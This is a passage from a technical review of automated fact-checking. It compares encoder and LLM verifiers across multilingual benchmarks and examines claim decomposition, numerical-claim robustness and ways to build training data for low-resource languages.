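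|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 270 million | All weights trained | **57.7** | **47.6** | **43.2** |
| XLM-R base | 270 million | Output layer trained | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| mT5 base | 580 million | All weights trained | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | LoRA, claim only | 16.9 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | LoRA, with evidence | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | Seven examples, with evidence | 14.8 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
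| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | LoRA, with evidence | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The smallest model scored highest, by more than 40 points. The LLMs' scores are so low that they show barely any fact-checking ability. With evidence, Qwen 2.5 got 39.5% of verdicts right on familiar sources, almost exactly the share of training claims labelled "false" (39.4%). A program that always answered "false" would have about the same accuracy on a test with the same mix of labels, and a macro-F1 of about 8%.

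Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that an encoder has an advantage because it relates every token to every other, while each token in these LLMs can draw only on the tokens before it. This can't explain much, since the LLM writes its answer after the prompt and can draw on all of it. They also point to the unbalanced labels, but XLM-R was trained on the same claims.

Tests of SEEK give a better clue. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on X-FACT, and the model reached 67% on familiar sources with passages from full web pages. Even with search snippets it reached 40%, compared with 14% for Shcharbakova and colleagues, who also used short snippets.

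That difference probably comes from the training and from how the software handled the answers. Shcharbakova and colleagues compressed the LLMs' weights to 4 bits to save memory, and used some randomness when generating answers. They ran 60 searches for good training settings for the full XLM-R and 90 for the version with only the output layer trained, but tried far fewer settings for the LLMs. XLM-R also has a fixed output for each of the seven labels. An LLM writes its label as text, which a program then has to match to the list. This matching can go wrong because "true" is also part of "mostly true" and "partly true/misleading". Shcharbakova and colleagues left checking for such problems to later work. Their result is good evidence that a small encoder can handle seven labels in many languages, but weak evidence about what an LLM of 7 to 12 billion parameters can do.

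SemViQA allows a more controlled comparison. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned the small LLM Qwen2.5-1.5B to select an evidence sentence and give a verdict. On the ViWikiFC dataset, its verdicts were right for 65.18% of claims. When the encoder XLM-R gave the verdict from the sentences Qwen had selected, accuracy rose to 78.10%. On ISE-DSC01, the difference was only 3 points. XLM-R was also trained for up to 20 passes through the data, compared with one for Qwen.

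### Accuracy, speed and cost in a commercial system

Stronger LLMs do much better. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, Amatya and Setty (2026) compared a small encoder with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8b in June 2026. Their company, Factiverse, sells the encoder as part of a product for fact-checkers and newsrooms. They published the test data and evaluation code but kept the training data confidential.

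Their verifier is mmBERT-base, a multilingual encoder with 278 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 46,619 examples, using real fact-checks and corrections from experts who use the product. They left out some refuted claims, which dominated the data, to give every label equal weight. The encoder labels each passage separately as Supports, Refutes or Mixed, where Mixed includes inconclusive evidence. The system then combines these labels into a verdict.

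The test measured the labels for single passages, using 300 claim-passage pairs in each of 28 languages, divided equally among the three labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1, English | Median time per decision | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiverse encoder | 64.6% | 0.621 | **0.804** | **3.7 ms** | **$0.008** |
| Qwen3-8b | 60.9% | 0.602 | 0.616 | 136 ms | $0.029 |
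| GPT-5.2 | **66.6%** | **0.646** | 0.671 | 1,006 ms | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.612 | 0.605 | 1,153 ms | $5.40 |

GPT-5.2 had the best average, but Amatya and Setty repeatedly resampled the languages and found that its lead over the encoder could be due to chance. The resampling also showed no clear difference between the encoder and Claude. All four models were wrong on at least a third of the pairs.

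The encoder is far ahead of GPT-5.2 in English, so it must be behind on average in the other languages. Amatya and Setty write that the encoder "degrades more gracefully" in lower-resource languages, but they report that GPT-5.2 and Claude beat it by large margins in Amharic, Hindi and Akan, the language that includes Twi. They attribute its remaining weakness to a lack of training examples in such languages. A developer who wants verdicts in Amharic therefore can't rely on the 28-language average.

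The test partly favours the encoder, which had learned from thousands of examples how Factiverse's experts use "Mixed", while the LLMs had only a one-line definition and one solved example. The prompt also required the LLMs to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. On the other hand, the LLMs relied more on phrases that give the answer away, such as "mostly true" in a passage from a fact-check. Their accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points when Amatya and Setty removed these phrases, while the encoder's changed little because its training data had no such phrases.

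The encoder's advantage in speed is much clearer, although the times aren't quite comparable. It ran on the company's own graphics card and handled 16 pairs at once, while the times for GPT-5.2 and Claude include network delays. The cost estimates are rougher. Qwen3-8b took 37 times as long as the encoder on the same card, but its listed cost is less than 4 times as high, so one of the two figures is probably off by a factor of about ten.

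On rough estimates, the choice of model affects cost mainly at high volume. A newsroom that checks ten claims a day against 20 passages each needs 200 decisions, which would cost about 14 cents with GPT-5.2. A service that screens 10,000 posts a day this way needs 200,000 decisions, which would cost about $140 with GPT-5.2, $1,080 with Claude and $1.60 with the encoder. Newsrooms that can't send confidential material to an outside company also have a reason to run a model on their own machines, whatever the volume.

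### Verdicts in ten African languages

For most of AfrIFact's ten African languages, a developer would struggle to collect 46,619 training examples. Azime and colleagues therefore tested how well LLMs give verdicts without training on the task. They supplied the right document with each claim, so retrieval errors could not affect the results. One version of the prompt also repeated the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. They tested each model both without solved examples and with three, one for each label.

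The table gives average accuracy in percent over the ten languages. The first number in each cell is the score without examples and the second is the score with three. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Health, document only | Health, evidence marked | Culture and news, document only | Culture and news, evidence marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueGemma-12B | 34 / 34 | 36 / 38 | 35 / 37 | 35 / 39 |
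| AfriqueQwen-14B | 33 / 69 | 34 / 77 | 36 / 60 | 35 / 71 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 26 / 38 | 35 / 47 | 39 / 46 | 36 / 55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61 / 56 | 58 / 59 | 59 / 57 | 67 / 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83 / 81 | 79 / 78 | 80 / 80 | 82 / 83 |

Without examples in the prompt, many of the open models were close to chance. With three examples, AfriqueQwen-14B, which has had extra training on African languages, rose from 34% to 77% on health claims. Three examples can't teach a model Hausa or medicine, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed.

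Without examples, its accuracy on health claims with marked evidence was exactly 33.24% in six languages, including English. A program that gave every claim the same label would produce that pattern. The model probably failed to infer what kind of answer the prompt required until examples were added. But examples don't always solve the problem, since AfriqueGemma-12B, from the same project, stayed below 40% with them.

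With three examples and marked evidence, AfriqueQwen-14B beat GPT-5.2 on health claims in seven of the ten languages. In Hausa it scored 84% against 78%. It did much worse than GPT-5.2 in Twi (58% against 76%) and Wolof (55% against 75%), the two languages with the least web text. GPT-5.2 had the better average because its scores varied less, from 75% in Wolof to 80% in Swahili. GPT-5.2's scores on culture and news varied more. With only the document and no examples, it scored from 69% in isiZulu to 92% in Twi, and 98% in English.

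Azime and colleagues spent close to $400 on the GPT-5.2 tests. If that covered all four versions of the 14,828 test claims, 1,000 verdicts cost roughly $7, about ten times Factiverse's estimate for the same model. The difference is presumably because each prompt contained a whole document.

Fine-tuning AfriqueQwen-14B on AfrIFact's 2,328 training claims with ordinary LoRA raised its average on health claims with marked evidence from 34% to 57%. QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the original weights with fewer bits, reached 60% with 8 bits but only 45% with 4. Training all the weights left the model at 33%.

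The best fine-tuned version was 17 points worse than the original model with three examples in its prompt. Azime and colleagues did not search for good training settings, and the failure of full fine-tuning suggests that their settings were poor. The 8-bit version also beat ordinary LoRA, which keeps the original weights at higher precision and would normally do at least as well. These results are a reason to try three examples first, which takes an afternoon, but they don't show that fine-tuning is worse than prompting in African languages. The weak 4-bit result also gives more reason to doubt the 4-bit compression in the X-FACT study.

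### When pointing out the evidence helps

Azime and colleagues found that marking the evidence did not consistently improve accuracy until they fine-tuned the model. GPT-5.2's average on health claims fell from 83% to 79%. They suggest the models often rely on what they learned in training instead of the evidence.

The test measures whether pointing out the right sentences helps, not whether evidence helps, because the version without marked evidence still contained the whole document. A strong model may find those sentences by itself. A model that gives nearly every claim the same label can't benefit from any evidence, so most of the scores without examples have little bearing on whether evidence helps.

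Azime and colleagues also found that, on health claims, marking the evidence led to fewer wrong Supported verdicts but more NEI verdicts. One possible reason is that a few sentences repeated out of context look less conclusive than the full document. On culture and news, marking the evidence mostly helped the models recognise claims that really were NEI.

After fine-tuning, marked evidence raised the 8-bit model's score on health claims from 47% to 60%. On culture and news claims, it raised the score only from 49% to 50%, so fine-tuning did not teach the model to use evidence in general. The difference may come from the way annotators handled NEI. They selected sentences for every culture and news claim, but for health claims they marked sentences that support or refute the claim. If the prompts for NEI health claims therefore had no marked sentences, the model could have learned to answer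 NEI whenever a prompt had none.

Marked evidence also helps when models are given three examples instead of being fine-tuned. It raised AfriqueQwen-14B's accuracy by 9 points on health and 11 on culture and news, and Qwen-3-14B's by about 9 points on each. Models seem to need a clear idea of the task, from either examples or training, before they can use the evidence well.

The X-FACT results fit this only loosely. Evidence lowered Qwen 2.5's score by one point on familiar sources, which Shcharbakova and colleagues take as a sign that LLMs have trouble using evidence. But on new sources and new languages, evidence raised the model's score by about 4 points. All the scores are so low that small differences mean little.

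### Moving to a new subject

A verifier that works on one kind of claim may fail on another. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues tested nine systems on four English datasets: AVeriTeC, the biomedical SciFact, and two climate datasets, ClimateCheck (social-media posts) and ClimateFEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia). SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the two best systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for some of the systems.

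| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Word weights, claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer encoder, claim only | 37.8 | 43.8 | **60.7** | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BM25 evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
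| SANCTUARY | **48.2** | **70.0** | 31.5 | **38.9** |

SANCTUARY came first on three datasets but did no better than random labels on ClimateCheck, where a simple classifier that used the words of the claim and no evidence scored almost twice as high.

The ClimateCheck result shows that the verdict can often be predicted from the wording of the posts. A verifier could therefore score well on that dataset without using any evidence, but it would be useless on a new rumour written in a different style. The comparison doesn't show that simple classifiers transfer better, because Usmanova and colleagues trained the word-weight classifier and Longformer separately on each dataset's own training claims, while the two competition systems came from AVeriTeC and had no such training.

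Bad evidence explains another part of the drop. When Llama 3.1 70B received passages retrieved by BM25, its accuracy rose by 7 points on AVeriTeC and 20 on ClimateFEVER, but fell by 19 on ClimateCheck, where BM25 rarely found the right scientific abstracts. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 24 points on ClimateCheck. A stronger closed model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone, so irrelevant passages can hurt even a stronger verifier.

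Small differences between systems' scores mean little on these datasets. Usmanova and colleagues had two LLMs, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review 40 apparent errors, and both judged 38% of them to be annotation mistakes or debatable cases. They therefore treat gaps of less than about 5 points as noise. By that standard, SANCTUARY, which narrowly came first on ClimateFEVER, tied with the word-weight classifier.

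All four datasets are in English, so they test a change of subject without a change of language, whereas low-resource tests often change both at once. X-FACT allows a rough comparison of the two. XLM-R's macro-F1 fell by 10 points on claims from new fact-checking sites in familiar languages, and by 14.5 points on claims in new languages. The new-language claims also came from sites the model had not seen, so much of the 14.5-point drop may be due to the new source, with its own topics and its own way of using the labels, rather than the new language.

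## Verifying claims that combine several facts

Verifiers also have trouble with claims that combine several facts, even in a familiar language and on a familiar subject. The evidence may be spread over several documents, so no single passage is enough to verify or refute the claim. The verdict also depends on how the facts relate to each other.

### What makes these claims hard

Several of the examples below come from the competition report *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025).

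- Linked facts: "The writer of *Purple Hibiscus* was born before Nigeria became independent." The claim gives neither the writer's name nor the two dates, so a search for its words may miss all three.
- Numbers and comparisons: a vaccine safety body recorded 20 times as many adverse reactions to COVID vaccines as Australia's regulator. The system needs both counts, for the same period and the same kind of reaction, and then has to divide.
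- Dates: the 1974 film *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of Aerosmith's song "Walk This Way". This can only be true if the title came after the film.
- Negation: "The university has not denied the story about the Emir." A report of the denial shares most of these words but refutes the claim.
- Ambiguous words: unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, or over 10% if it includes people who have stopped looking for work. Either figure could be "the unemployment rate".
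- A true statement that implies something false: "CDC quietly deletes 6,000 COVID vaccine deaths from its website". V and colleagues say this exaggerates a clerical correction. The figure could be accurate even though the hint of a cover-up is false.

The usual method is decomposition, which means splitting the claim into parts and checking each one separately. It suits claims that link or compare facts, where each part needs its own search. It does little for a claim that misleads by combining facts, because no single part contains the false suggestion.

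### Splitting the claim and combining the answers

Decomposition has four steps:

1. Split the claim into sub-claims or questions that each make sense alone.
2. Retrieve evidence for each one.
3. Give each sub-claim a verdict, or answer each question.
4. Combine the results into a verdict on the whole claim.

Suppose a post says that the Emir of Kano was at Northwest University, that he was there to clear a carry-over, and that 500 students watched him do it. Suppose also that no report gives the size of the audience.

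| Sub-claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Emir of Kano was at Northwest University | The video shows him at a public lecture there | Supported |
| The Emir of Kano came to Northwest University to clear a carry-over | The university denies the story | Refuted |
| 500 students watched the Emir of Kano | None found | NEI |

If "and" joins the parts, the whole claim is Refuted if any part is Refuted, NEI if no part is Refuted but at least one is NEI, and Supported only if every part is Supported. The post is therefore Refuted, despite the missing evidence about the audience. A system could stop searching once it has refuted one part. A majority vote would work poorly because it would end in a three-way tie here.

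This rule doesn't fit every claim. A claim with "or" is true if any one part is true, and a claim with "because" also depends on whether the stated cause is correct. Fact-checkers often rate a claim with both true and false parts "half true", and the competition's data have a "Conflicting" label for such claims. The rule would label many of them "Refuted".

### How errors add up

Suppose a claim has four true parts and the system judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of getting all four right. To reach 90% on the whole claim, it would need about 97.4% on each part. Splitting the claim too finely lowers the chance of getting every part right, to 43% with eight parts at 90% each.

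The "and" rule is more accurate on false claims. Suppose one of the four parts is false and the system answers only Supported or Refuted. It wrongly supports the claim only if it misses the false part and judges the other three correctly, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7%. The system therefore refutes about 93% of these false claims, sometimes for the wrong reason, but it also refutes 34% of the true ones.

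In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the system names the wrong writer for *Purple Hibiscus*, it will also look up the wrong person's date of birth.

### BiDeV and the number of reasoning steps

ProgramFC, from 2023, was an early system for such claims. It uses an LLM to turn the claim into a short program of questions and checks, in which one step can use the answer to an earlier one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BiDeV*, added a stage that fills in missing information before the split. For the claim about *Purple Hibiscus*, it would work roughly like this:

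1. An LLM looks for something the claim leaves unspecified and asks about it: who wrote *Purple Hibiscus*?
2. The system retrieves text, an LLM removes irrelevant paragraphs, and a smaller model answers from the rest: Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie.
3. An LLM writes the answer into the claim. The first three steps run three times, which here also adds Adichie's birth in 1977 and Nigeria's independence in 1960.
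4. An LLM splits the rewritten claim into short statements and replaces pronouns with names.
5. The smaller model checks each statement against filtered evidence. The claim is Supported only if every statement is.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo as the LLM and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL as the smaller model. They tested BiDeV on HOVER, a set of English claims that need two, three or four linked facts from Wikipedia. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, first with the annotators' evidence and then with evidence from a BM25 search. Because HOVER has two labels, random guessing would score about 50.

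| System | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, no splitting | 73.7 / 69.0 | 65.7 / 60.2 | 58.1 / 55.4 |
| DeBERTaV3 encoder, no splitting | 77.2 / 68.7 | 66.0 / 60.8 | 60.5 / 56.0 |
| ProgramFC, run with gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.6 / 69.9 | 66.8 / 61.2 | 65.0 / 58.2 |
| BiDeV | **77.6** / **73.4** | **69.9** / **63.6** | **70.6** / **60.4** |

When the models are given the right evidence, BiDeV leads FLAN-T5 by 4 points on two-fact claims and by almost 13 on four-fact claims. The encoder nearly matches BiDeV on two-fact claims but falls well behind on four-fact claims. This is good evidence that splitting a claim helps when verifying it takes many steps.

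BiDeV helps less when it has to find the evidence itself. On four-fact claims, its lead over FLAN-T5 drops to 5 points, and it scores only about 10 points above guessing. A wrong passage in the first round can put the wrong name into the claim, and every later search then uses that name.

When Liu and colleagues removed each component in turn, performance fell most without the step for asking about missing information. Finding out who "the writer" is therefore seems to matter more than splitting the sentence. But gpt-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current LLMs, which may do much of this work in one call by writing out their reasoning, so the gain from a separate system could be smaller today.

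### CREDENCE: checking the split

A bad split can spoil every later step. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, built a system that looks for faults in the sub-claims and repairs them. An LLM first splits the sentence, and then software applies three checks:

- A grammar parser looks for sub-claims that still contain more than one statement.
- A name recogniser and a set of patterns look for names, dates and numbers that the split has lost.
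- An embedding model flags two sub-claims as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.92.

Simple rules fix some faults by splitting a sub-claim again or restoring a lost name. If faults remain, Tran, Mai and Le let the LLM try only once more, because it can create new faults while fixing old ones.

In one example, the claim is that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. The system first splits this into sub-claims, but the second begins with "He", which makes it useless as a search query. The system then replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein".

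They measure lost details by the entity preservation rate:

- rate = names, dates and numbers from the sentence that appear in at least one sub-claim / all names, dates and numbers in the sentence

The rate was between 0.94 and 1.00 on social-media and Wikipedia sentences, but as low as 0.824 on news, across four LLMs ranging from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The repair rules reduced the share of sub-claims containing more than one statement by 47 to 100%. On the Wikipedia sentences, Qwen3-8B with all the checks performed as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Flash without them.

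The entity preservation rate misses some important faults. The Einstein split had a perfect score even before the repair because his name appeared in the first sub-claim, so a separate check had to catch the pronoun. The system also treats a clause that begins with "because" as a separate statement. It would split "Prices rose because the government ended the fuel subsidy" into "Prices rose" and "The government ended the fuel subsidy". Both could be true even if ending the subsidy did not cause the rise, and none of the three checks detects a lost "because".

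### Asking questions: AVeriTeC in 2025

Instead of sub-claims, many systems generate questions, as the annotators of AVeriTeC did. *OldJoe at AVeriTeC* (Ftouhi, Dsouza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that leaked documents showed the Trump administration saying the singer Billie Eilish was destroying the country. The system generated a question about whether any official document contained that statement. The evidence showed that the documents recorded Eilish's own remark about Trump, which *The Washington Post* had first attributed to officials before correcting its story. A search for the claim's words could easily have returned the uncorrected version.

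OldJoe generates four questions per claim, turns each into several search queries, and answers each question from up to ten passages. The LLM then judges the whole claim using all the questions and answers. This preserves relations such as "because" that the "and" rule ignores, though the LLM can still combine the answers wrongly.

SANCTUARY, by Dharamvaram and Hakak (2025), predicts a verdict before searching for evidence. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 first labels the claim Supported, Refuted or Conflicting. It then generates questions and hypothetical passages that might answer them, and the system uses these as search queries. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter LLM, gives the final verdict based on the retrieved passages. A hypothetical passage may resemble a news report more than the claim does, which helps the search. But if the first prediction is wrong, the system may search mainly for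 evidence that supports the wrong verdict.

The 2025 competition allowed only open models and required systems to average less than a minute per claim on one graphics card with about 23 gigabytes of memory. The 1,000 test claims dated from 2024 or later. Under the new scoring, a correct verdict counted only if the system also found more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. The middle columns of the table show the share of facts covered by the questions alone and by the questions with their answers.

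| System | Questions | Questions and answers | Final score | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU (winner) | 0.200 | **0.477** | **0.332** | 53.7 |
| HUMANE | 0.193 | 0.430 | 0.271 | **29.2** |
| SANCTUARY | 0.156 | 0.410 | 0.253 | 31.7 |
| Organisers' baseline | **0.272** | 0.336 | 0.202 | 33.9 |
| OldJoe | 0.182 | 0.387 | 0.151 | 84.6 |

The baseline had the best questions but the worst answers, and a good question is of little use if the search can't find an answer. Dharamvaram and Hakak note that AIC CTU's 2024 system retrieved passages first and wrote its questions from them, which guarantees some evidence for each question.

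*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the previous contest scored 63%. That contest used the older scoring formula and allowed closed models such as GPT-4o, so the lower scores in 2025 don't mean that systems got worse.

### Numbers and dates: CheckThat! in 2025

The 2025 CheckThat! competition tested claims with numbers or dates in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the English training data, 47% of claims cited statistics, 27% concerned dates, 15% gave a range and 11% made a comparison. The organisers supplied 100 pieces of evidence per claim from a BM25 search and excluded fact-checking sites to prevent leakage. They labelled English and Spanish claims True, False or Conflicting, but used only True and False for Arabic because it had too few conflicting claims.

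The table gives macro-F1 in percent. The last column, calculated from the label counts, is the score of a program that always answers "False".

| Language | Test claims | Labels | Best team | Second team | Always "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 482 | 2 | 96.15 | 63.52 | 36.41 |
| English | 3,656 | 3 | 59.54 | 55.70 | 25.57 |
| Spanish | 1,806 | 3 | 50.34 | 35.95 | 30.67 |

Le, Badache and colleagues (2025) won in all three languages. They used QwQ-32B to write questions, an embedding model to retrieve evidence, and a fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to give the verdict. In English, only their system beat the organisers' earlier baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest English score, 25.57, equals what the program that always answers "False" would get.

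The Arabic result is suspiciously high. V and colleagues point to the missing Conflicting label and the winner's better retrieval, but the second team had the same two labels and scored 33 points lower. The Arabic claims came from news outlets, social media and fact-checking sites. If most of the true claims came from one kind of source and most of the false claims from another, a fine-tuned model could learn to tell them apart by style.

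Teams also had trouble matching their validation results on new claims. Hazarika, Devadiga and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, translated the Arabic and Spanish training claims into English to get more examples of the rarer labels. Their macro-F1 on the validation claims rose from 58.2% to 68.6%, but the system scored only 55.7% on the official English test. They also tried having LLMs with up to 70 billion parameters give the verdict directly, but these reached at most 49% on validation. Heil and Pramov (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, got no benefit from longer evidence or from a tokenizer that reads numbers from right to left, and concluded that evidence quality was the main limit.

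### Ranking chains of reasoning: CheckThat! in 2026

The 2026 edition kept the three languages but changed the task. For each training claim, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. Struß and colleagues explain that a system has to rank these chains by how well they lead to the right verdict, then give its own verdict. The final score is the average of macro-F1 and recall@5, the share of correct chains that appear in the top five. Recall@5 is low by design, since if 15 of the 20 chains are correct, the top five can contain at most a third of them.

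A sample published in CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* (2026) shows a flaw in the labels. The claim is about a photo from a hacked account, and the 15 reasoning chains contain no evidence for or against it. The natural verdict would be "not enough information", but the task doesn't have that label. Nine chains end in False and six in Conflicting, which is the official label. A system that learns to pick the chains matching the official label here is mostly learning the labelling convention.

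*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 58.98% in English with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 84.85% in Arabic with AraBERT, an encoder trained on Arabic. Other teams in the contest may have scored higher. AraBERT did slightly better than a general BERT model, which scored 82.32% in Arabic. The ranking models received only the claim and each chain's verdict, without the evidence or the reasoning. Scoring almost 85% without them adds to the suspicion that the wording of the Arabic claims reveals many of the correct verdicts.

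They also tested decomposition, which lowered the English macro-F1 from 58.98% to 55.79%. (Without decomposition, the F1 scores for the three labels average 57.98%, so the real drop may be a point smaller.) The method was crude. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model split each claim into at most two parts, and each part received the whole claim's verdict as its training label. If one wrong figure made a claim False, its true part was also labelled False. F1 on True claims fell by almost 8 points, which is consistent with these wrong labels causing the drop. The result shows that bad labels for sub-claims can do harm, but it is weak evidence about better forms of decomposition.

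### When the verifier ignores the number

Even if a claim is split perfectly, the verifier still has to compare the figures. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) made true English claims false by changing their numbers, for example changing an unemployment rate of "3.5%" to "six percent". They supplied the correct evidence, so the models only had to notice the mismatch. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5.4 Pro and for two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B.

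| Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims | Qwen3-8B, also trained on altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true | 78.1 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Different number, often in words | 86.1 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
| Random number | 90.1 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| Inverted number | 39.2 | 7.7 | 98.1 |
| Number replaced by # signs | 17.0 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| All altered claims | 74.0 | 8.7 | 97.7 |

The middle column is the most worrying. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly labelled nearly all the true claims, but it still labelled them true after the number had changed, apparently because it relied on their other words. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed this. Adding altered claims to the training data almost removed the problem, even in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which reached 88.4%.

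GPT-5.4 Pro's low average is less worrying than it looks because most of its errors came from claims whose number was hidden by # signs. Aarnes and Setty count these claims as false, but someone who reads that unemployment fell to "####" would more naturally say that there is nothing to check. Without these claims, the model's average would be about 87%. The fine-tuned model scored perfectly on them mostly because it had learned to label them false, since accuracy fell to 13% when the training data excluded them.

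The training improved results in Spanish even though it included no Spanish examples. Accuracy rose only from 96.4% to 97.5%, but macro-F1, which is more informative because most of the test claims were false, rose from 76.9% to 85.3%.

### When splitting is worth the cost

The main objection to decomposition is that it discards context. V and colleagues demonstrate their question-writing on a claim that discretionary spending rose by more than 20% in two years without the stimulus and by more than 80% with it. The first question is only whether spending increased. The answer would be "yes" for any increase, so a later question has to include the figures.

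Splitting a claim can also introduce errors, and the best size for the pieces varies. Tran, Mai and Le cite one study that found splitting too finely was harmful and another in which the best size depended on the verifier. They also cite a system trained to produce pieces that suit its verifier, which raised macro-F1 by up to 6.24 points.

The computation and time required are easier to estimate. BiDeV needs about 17 model calls for a claim it splits into two statements: four in each of three rounds, one for the split, and two for each statement. OldJoe took 85 seconds per claim, well over the competition's limit. The extra computation and time don't help with claims about a single fact.

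The HOVER results are the strongest evidence for splitting claims, especially claims that never name the person or event they depend on. A sensible compromise is to split only claims that need more than one search, copy the full names and dates into every part, and give the final verifier the original claim along with the answers for each part. The verifier can then detect a causal link that was lost in splitting or a figure that none of the parts covered.

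### What may fail in low-resource languages

None of these results comes from a low-resource language. HOVER and AVeriTeC are in English, CREDENCE uses English tools, and the CheckThat! competitions covered English, Spanish and Arabic. Struß and colleagues name low-resource languages as a goal for later editions. UrduFactCheck splits Urdu texts into claims, but its comparison of search strategies doesn't isolate the effect of the splitting. Any estimate of how much decomposition would help in Hausa or Wolof is therefore largely a guess.

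Writing the questions is probably the first weak point. An LLM that writes poor Wolof may ask about the wrong thing or leave out a name, and every later step depends on the question. CREDENCE's checks rely on an English parser, name recogniser and embedding model, all of which would need replacing. Writing the questions in English avoids this problem but requires translating the claim first.

Translation can introduce factual errors. The Yorùbá pronoun "ó" can mean "he", "she" or "it", so translating it into English requires choosing one, and a system that splits the claim into separate facts may then attach a statement to the wrong person. Numbers and dates can also be misread. In Vietnamese, "1.500" normally means fifteen hundred, not one and a half. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one, so an Amharic claim and an English report can give different years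 for the same event and both be right.

Systems such as SANCTUARY also rely on the LLM's existing knowledge to guess a verdict and generate hypothetical passages to search for. This may work for a claim about an American president, but for a rumour about a district official in northern Nigeria, the LLM may lack information about both the person and the local meaning of "carry-over", and its passages would misdirect the search. A local fact-checker could write better questions in a minute or two, and a developer could collect a few hundred of them to test whether splitting claims works better than a single search in that language.

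## Building training data and transferring to a new language

A team working in Hausa or Wolof may have only a few hundred labelled claims, or none, to train a verifier. It can train on labelled claims in other languages, translate those claims, generate new ones with software, or pay native speakers to write and label them. It can also translate each incoming claim into English and use an English verifier.

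| Approach | What goes in | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | A multilingual model and labelled claims in other languages | A few hours of computing | Poor knowledge of the new language; habits learned from the original sources |
| Translating training data | A labelled dataset, usually English, and a translation system | One large translation job, plus corrections | Mistranslations, wrong labels, foreign topics |
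| Translating each claim into English | A translation system and an English verifier | A translation for every claim the system ever checks | Lost names, idioms and context |
| Generating claims | Texts in the language and models that write claims from them | Building the generator | Wrong labels, unnatural wording |
| Native annotation | Native speakers, guidelines and evidence | Wages | Disagreements between annotators; too few claims |

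Native annotation is usually the most expensive approach. AfrIFact used three annotators per claim, and if each spent ten minutes on a claim, 1,000 claims would take 500 hours. The other approaches replace most of that work with computing, but a team still needs some native claims to measure how many errors those approaches introduce.

### X-FACT and its three tests

Many tests of transfer between languages use *X-FACT*, a dataset built by Gupta and Srikumar (2021). They collected claims and verdicts from non-English fact-checking sites, leaving out sites without a rating scale. They dropped 54 of the remaining 85 sites because a single verdict covered more than 80% of each one's claims, and also dropped sites with fewer than 60 claims. This left 31,189 claims in 25 languages. The verdicts in the dataset are therefore more balanced than those of most fact-checkers. It has no claims in Telugu,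 Urdu, Vietnamese or any of AfrIFact's ten African languages.

Each site had its own ratings, so Gupta and Srikumar translated them into English and mapped them by hand to seven labels, after consulting the fact-checking organisation Factly. For example, a Brazilian site's "Exagerado" ("exaggerated") became Partly True. They used snippets from the top five Google results for each claim as evidence.

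The first of the three test sets has the same languages and sites as the training claims. The second has languages from the training set but new sites, and the third has new languages, which also means new sites. The percentages below come from the label counts in Kumar and colleagues' work on SEEK.

| | Training | Familiar sources | New sources | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 19,079 | 3,826 | 2,368 | 3,381 |
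| Languages | 13 | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| True | 21% | 22% | 14% | 10% |
| Mostly true | 7% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Partly true or misleading | 23% | 22% | 32% | 23% |
| Mostly false | 4% | 4% | 0% | 12% |
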